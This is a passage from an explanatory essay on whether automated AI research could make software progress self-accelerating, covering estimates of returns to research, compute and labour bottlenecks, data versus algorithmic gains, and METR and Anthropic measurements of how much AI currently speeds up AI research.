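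Eth and Davidson then adjusted the vision figure, because it covers only the efficiency of training. Including gains from better prompting and better tools around a finished model might raise the return by up to a factor of two. Counting the new abilities that better software gives models, and not only the compute it saves on existing tasks, might double the return again. With these adjustments, their best guess for the return was 1 to 4.

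However, all historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and every increase in scale opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for. Neither would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to between 0.5 and 2.

The direction of each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes are guesses, and they affect the result more than the data do. Quadrupling the vision estimate and then halving it leaves it well above one, but halving it without the upward adjustments leaves it at 0.7. Most of the measurements also concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run one.

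Later estimates have stayed close to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reviewed this work and estimated about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

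In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated a return of about 1 using data on language models themselves. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and that staff and experimental computing power at the leading companies roughly triple too. The same simple division gave a figure three times too high for chess. The result also depends on the rate of progress, and they list another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would give a return of 2.1. But their measure of research effort includes computing power as well as people, so extra AI labour alone would bring a smaller return.

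None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below one. But they make very low returns, like the 0.3 for the American economy, look unlikely for software.

### How fast and how far

Software can still improve quickly when the return is below one. Eth and Davidson imagined that software was doubling every month when AI took over all the research. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold within a year, which they thought comparable to the yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems in 2025, including growth from buying more chips. With a return of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

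The range that Davidson and Houlden used covers even more varied outcomes. If the first doubling again takes one month and λ is 1, then at their central value of 1.2 each doubling is 11% shorter than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after about nine months. At 0.4, software improves eightfold in the first year and then much more slowly. At 3.6, the equation reaches infinity after ten or eleven weeks.

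Since software can't improve forever, Davidson and Houlden added a ceiling on its progress, along with an uncertain speed-up when AI takes over the research. They concluded that a software explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to fit in more than ten.

The ceiling is the weakest part of that forecast. Davidson estimated it by asking people how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. A low return would still prevent those explosions, no matter how high the ceiling is.

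Training time could also slow progress, because it limits how short the generation time can be. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could finish its training run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Repeating this would make runs shorter and shorter, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. But the part of each gain used to shorten training can't also be used to increase capability.

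The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats takeoff in more detail, forecasting a series of milestones from full automation of coding to superintelligence. After coding is automated, the main driver is "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Better taste yields more progress per experiment, which speeds up the arrival of AI with still better taste. The model also projects fast growth in computing power, so takeoff can be quick even if software does not pass the threshold on its own.

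METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised an early version for depending too heavily on one parameter, which describes whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that by August the forecasters had found this method inadequate too, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

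The forecasts then moved sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as their median date for AI that beats the top experts in general. If both forecasts come true, the second milestone will follow the first by about half a year at most.

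The length of that gap depends heavily on research taste, which ronbodkin split into two skills. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the larger run shows whether the prediction was right. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the original model, taste improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how widely researchers differ) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the projected date for AI that beats top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029. There is very little evidence about which rate is right.

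### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation with AI labour has one technology and one kind of worker. For anything more complicated, Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule. Draw each quantity as a point, and an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Label every arrow with its elasticity. Then multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from *A* back to the speed at which *A* improves, add up the loops, and compare the total with one:

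Σ (over loops) Π (elasticities along the loop) > 1

The earlier result is a special case in which *A* affects its own improvement in two ways. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − β, because earlier discoveries make later ones harder or easier. The other effect works through AI labour. A 1% gain in efficiency gives 1% more labour, which makes ideas arrive λ% faster, so this loop has a strength of 1 × λ. The two effects add up to 1 + λ − β.

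A similar calculation makes room for the fact that AI does only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

In the simplest model, the last two factors multiply to one, so the condition becomes λ/β > 1. In practice, the middle factor is the hardest to measure. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.3% to effective research, because people still do most of the work, the return would have to exceed 3.3. As AI takes over more of it, the return needed to pass the threshold falls. The whole loop could therefore become strong enough to pass the threshold even if the return in software stayed the same for years.

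By their September figures, the loop was still too weak but getting stronger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws on newer evidence from Anthropic and warns that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. The rule tests whether it does. AI could double the pace of research once, with no further acceleration, without the total ever passing one.

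Feedback loops through other technologies also count. Better AI might design better chips, or earn money that pays for more of them. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain it together. When several stocks grow at once, such as algorithms, chips and data, a simple sum doesn't cover every case. The elasticities form a matrix that records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of the others, and the test is whether the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for its overall strength, exceeds one.

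### How an acceleration can run out

The sum applies to only one moment, because elasticities change. Suppose β starts at 0.5, as in the first column of the earlier table, but rises by 0.1 after each doubling as the easy ideas run out. With λ at 1, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6.4, 5.2, 4.6, 4.2, 4.2, 4.6, 5.2 and 6.4 months. Growth is fastest during the sixth and seventh doublings, then slows. Software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about five years, but its efficiency stays finite. For the first two years, an observer would struggle to distinguish this path from the one with constant β, which reaches infinity in month 41.

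This is the temporary growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues warn of, and they describe two ways for it to end. In the first, AI is good at improving only part of the system. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no improvement can take it below 50. At first, a 1% improvement in the AI-assisted process makes training 0.5% more efficient. After the tenfold gain, it adds only 0.09%, and after the hundredfold gain, about 0.01%. Every feedback loop that runs through training weakens in the same proportion, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

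A low ceiling on improvement could also limit acceleration. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in efficiency, for example, but other parts of AI development have improved by many orders of magnitude and might continue to. Returns to research must fall to zero at the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, but Eth and Davidson see no reason for these limits to lie just above the human level. They add that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over the research earlier, when more of the easy progress remains.

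An acceleration might also continue without mattering much outside the laboratory. AI could become very good at tuning algorithms, which is easy to score, while its broader abilities improve slowly because they depend on data that are hard to get. The total for algorithmic efficiency would stay above one, but each gain would do less than the last for the tasks most people want done. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They note that it could spread if a system optimized only for benchmark scores discovered a method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples.

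## Compute, data and human labour as limits on AI research

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has so far been based on the assumption that research needs only researchers, who could become plentiful. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems.

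Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new idea for training works. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. A hundred researchers could each run ten a month, but a million could each run only one every 83 years. The larger group could choose experiments more carefully or try ideas on smaller models, but there may be a limit to how much this helps. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT model, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

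### What a hundred times more labour brings

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort *F* as a function of experimental compute *K* and labour *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two-thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending. With this γ and fixed compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows.

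| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below one, limited compute caps the speed of software progress, but the cap can be high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI could speed up progress about thirtyfold, enough to fit a decade of progress into four months. This assumes roughly equal weights on compute and labour. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the maximum speed-up is only 7.6-fold.

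The elasticity also changes the condition for software progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips. In the last section's notation, where λ/β is the return to research:

- If σ is above one, the return must exceed one, just as it would without a bottleneck.
- If σ is exactly one, (1 − γ) × λ/β must exceed one. With γ at two-thirds, the return must exceed three.
- If σ is below one, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

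Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models imply a return of about 0.96 before accounting for the bottleneck. In the middle case, the bottleneck reduces the effective return to a third of that.

### Four laboratories and two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company then uses six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.58.

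In the first version of the model, research needs labour and compute, and the size of the company's best models makes no difference. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so labour can replace compute fairly easily. In the second version, research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

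The same history of prices and spending can support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace labour, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, so that a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Wages hardly change, and companies spend a growing share of their money on compute. If research depends on the total amount of compute, companies are spending a larger share on an input that became cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace labour. If research depends on full-sized experiments, they are spending a larger share on an input that became more expensive, which suggests that labour can't easily replace it.

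Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have better data for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were right. Allowing for guesswork in the data gives standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which are too small to move either estimate across the threshold of one.

The assumed figures for research compute are a worse problem than random error in the data. Companies rarely publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu set them at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-sized experiments constant by assumption, although the second version is supposed to estimate how companies trade those experiments off against labour. Josh You's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies nine times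 as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. I therefore put little weight on the second estimate, though the idea behind it is plausible.

Even if research needs large experiments, better judgement could let researchers learn more from the same compute. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor of a thousand would not change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs might change it.

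Some evidence suggests that thinking can partly replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) expresses skill at choosing and interpreting experiments as a compute multiplier, meaning the extra computing power that the skill is worth. The multiplier for Anthropic's Opus 5.0 rose across four settings with progressively longer thinking. However, in a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and the agents' results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

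### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that more theory and more statistics on existing data will add little, and they propose experiments on three questions:

- How much software progress comes from better training data?
- How much less do researchers discover when they have less compute? Laboratories could assign compute budgets at random to find out.
- Do algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones?

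Researchers have run experiments on the first and third questions, but only with small models. The experiment with random budgets would most directly test substitution between labour and compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a version of it among the evidence they wanted. Their version would vary both labour and compute, and they suggest using AI labour to make it cheaper.

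They also suggest a still cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling one input reveals little about substitution. With equal weights, it multiplies research effort by 1.41 if σ is one and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and few managers could judge such a small difference. A hundredfold increase would separate the two cases clearly, but no manager has experienced one.

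### Gains that appear only at large scale

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, a type of network that was common before language models adopted today's Transformer design. Everything they tested accounted for a combined gain of only 7.9 times. Including other researchers' estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76 times.

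Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If this trend extends to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, switching to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to a factor of 3,360, of which the Transformer and the better rule account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

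This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated how much depends on scale. They assigned a constant twofold gain to the technique of activating only part of a network at a time, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times in large training runs.

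An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can seem to improve over time even if nobody changes it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the same modification that makes them twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers of the same size. Estimates of the return to research divide growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. If part of the growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, the return to research with a fixed stock of chips is lower than those estimates suggest.

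Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to a million then adds nothing until the company has more chips.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because growing compute made such algorithms useful. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't show how many such algorithms remain to be found, since the leading companies had little reason to look for them.

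Forethought adds that an explosion could be more likely if it started later, after another large increase in compute. Larger training runs may open up new sets of algorithms, and they make good ones easier to recognise. For example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A later explosion might therefore benefit from many improvements that are out of reach now.

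If algorithmic progress depends on compute, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on the length of task that AI can complete. Halving the growth of compute halved the growth of this length when experimental compute was the only input to algorithmic research, and reduced it by about 45% when researchers' labour was also an input.

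### Better algorithms or better data

Many gains credited to algorithms may come from data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a large effect. The main exceptions were new ways of training models on tasks with checkable answers and an added stage in the middle of training, and both depend heavily on their datasets.

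In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and datasets, using a typical published recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient, much less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

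The result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have less capacity to waste on poor text, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Many recipe changes also helped keep large training runs stable, which does not appear as an efficiency gain in a small run. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, which limits how much better filtering could improve them.

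A large role for data would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many ways of selecting data by training models on the resulting datasets. AI can also create training data by writing practice problems and checking the answers, which works best where a computer can verify them. Patel and Han did not test whether such artificial data can replace new human text.

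### Training runs that have to finish first

Even with unlimited labour, the generation time limits how fast research can proceed when each step depends on the result of the previous one. The ideas equation from the last section has no such limit, so it predicts almost instant progress if the number of researchers rises enough. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate.

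Forethought replies that companies can use efficiency gains to shorten training. This argument is weaker if the gains depend on scale. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 29 in a large run but only 8 in a small one, a company that shrinks its runs to shorten training loses part of the gain.

### Research tasks that AI does not speed up

Human labour can also be a bottleneck if AI is very good at some research tasks but unable to do others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Charles Jones of the ideas equation, models research as a large set of tasks that people or machines perform. In his main example, a third of the research budget goes to machines and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means the slowest tasks matter most.

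If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delay from those tasks would speed it up by a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on the human tasks would speed it up by another factor of 1.5. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and the rest needed things such as microscopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

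AI helps far more when it takes over tasks from people. If machines were infinitely capable, the speed-up would depend on how many current human tasks they could do.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over 80%, the machines need to become only about ten times as productive.

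Jones bases his estimate of the bottleneck's strength on an earlier study of research teams in hundreds of fields. That study varied the people in a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also points out that computers can do regression calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at a similar rate. The example is fair, but a computer that only does the arithmetic leaves every other task to the economist. Jones himself expects much larger gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research also needs experiments, but it is largely software design, so his figures for research in general may understate the gains in AI research.

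### When AI improves only one part of training

The last section described an acceleration that runs out because AI improves only one of two processes in training. To find when it stops, Cunningham and colleagues write the efficiencies of the two processes as *A*₁ and *A*₂, with AI improving only the second. Because the computing costs add, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

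Making the second process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by *s*%, where *s* is its share of the computing cost. Since *s* shrinks as the process gets cheaper, the condition for overall efficiency to keep accelerating becomes

*d* + *c* × *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1

Here *d* measures how past improvements to the second process affect the speed of new ones, and *c* measures how strongly overall efficiency speeds up the AI's work on that process. The last term accounts for the shrinking share. In an invented example, *d* is 0.5, *c* is 2, and the AI-assisted process starts with 90% of the cost.

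| Compute for the AI-assisted process | Compute for the other process | Total | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

The result is a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until training is five times as efficient as at the start and then slows. After that point, further progress can never bring more than another doubling, because the other process still needs 10 units. If the two processes had needed the same number of units at the start, the left side would have been exactly one and progress would not have accelerated.

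Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results can be checked using little compute, such as making a trained model run faster. Finding a better basic design for the network is harder, because testing one can take a large training run.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The last section mentioned an acceleration that has little effect outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues explain it by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the research loop to keep going.

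Suppose the loops affecting algorithmic efficiency add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates (the numbers here are invented). At first, a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 1%, but each further 1% gain in efficiency lowers that response by 0.3%. The total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so its growth rate falls while the growth rate of efficiency rises.

AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to define or takes years to judge. Software and mathematics also have economic value, so the division is not sharp.

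## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

In 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code as they did before AI agents, its researchers reported getting about four times as much done, and its models improved about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be true because they measure different stages of the work. A large speed-up at one stage usually leads to a smaller one at the next, because code is only part of what a researcher produces, researchers are only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one reason models improve.

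### Trials with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR measured how much AI helps experienced open-source developers by randomly deciding when they could use it. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that AI tools slowed the developers down by 20%, although they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools were far weaker than today's and some of the developers had little practice with them. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all.

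METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, METR (2026) found that 30 to 50% left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but if the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore considers its second result probably a lower bound on the time AI saves, and decided to change the trial's design.

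Neither trial covered research inside an AI company, where the staff have better models and far more computing power to run them.

### What researchers say about their own work

Surveys include the enthusiasts who were missing from the second trial, but they depend on people's ability to judge their own output. In a survey of technical workers published in May 2026, the median reported gain from AI was 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed (METR 2026). Value rises less than speed if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

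The same people put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was running in March 2025, found a slowdown, though it studied different people.

Staff at Anthropic report larger gains. Heavy users of Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3, according to figures wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate of about 4 times for Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. Cotra reports that informal estimates from staff had reached about 12 times by the autumn.

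Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat below 4. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Part of the rise from 2 to 4 to 12 may come from asking different people in different ways, since the first figure comes from heavy users, the second from a broader poll and the third from informal remarks. Exaggeration alone would not distort the proportional rise if people always exaggerated by the same factor.

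### From lines of code to research

Company records avoid the problem of self-assessment. Favaro and Clark reported for Anthropic that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure is based on lines of code and doesn't account for quality.

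METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers spend half their time coding before AI arrives, and AI helps only with coding. Output is then the square root of code multiplied by the square root of all other work, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much output.

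How much AI speeds up AI research barely depends on whether code can replace other work, such as thinking and planning experiments, because researchers choose how to spend their time.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
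| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move their time to that other work as coding gets faster. They would then merge eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which would also free a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

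The estimate falls if the new code is worth less than the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI, although that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase, and the gain in output falls to about 2 times. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 times, and mentions that others at METR disagree. The method assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so the gain is smaller if they write more code because it has become fun.

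Research also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. With those weights, if compute stays fixed, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold gain.

Favaro and Clark tried to measure judgement separately, since code reveals little about it. They took 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before the researcher took a detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%.

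But the researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when they had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time overall. The improvement between models is better evidence than either model's win rate, although a Claude judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

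AI does much better when someone else sets the goal. In Anthropic's standard test, a model rewrites the code that trains a small AI system so that the code runs as fast as possible. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would gain much less.

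In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

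OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had risen a hundredfold. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI evidently considers the agents worth the compute, but the figure does not measure what they discovered.

### How fast the models improve

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving. With the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers.

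The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

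METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica notes. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because METR had to leave out most of its evidence.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capabilities that compute does not explain, so if their overestimates of compute have grown over time, algorithms have improved faster than they thought. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research,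 so slower growth in training runs does not make experiments less important.

Cotra worked backwards from METR's figure to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally, doubling the pace with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
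3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra therefore puts the current gain at perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. It is close to the 12 times that employees report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast and algorithms normally provided half of it, the first two steps would give a gain of about 2.6 times, close to Kwa's estimate for the spring.

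Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" that large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

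### Is the feedback strong enough?

Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each gain in capability raises research effort by enough, so doubling the pace once is not sufficient. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the required increase using the three-factor condition from the section on diminishing returns.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year. With capability measured as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, they estimated from data on many models that its elasticity with respect to efficiency is 6.5. Tripling efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, to the ECI score.

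The missing factor is how much one more point raises research effort. With a return of 1, tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency, which adds those 7 points. The loop sustains itself only if 7 more points at least triple research effort, so each point must raise it by 1/6.5, or about 15%, with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

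Cunningham and colleagues compared the threshold with experience, using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the effect of AI on engineers was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of 0.56, well below the required 1.

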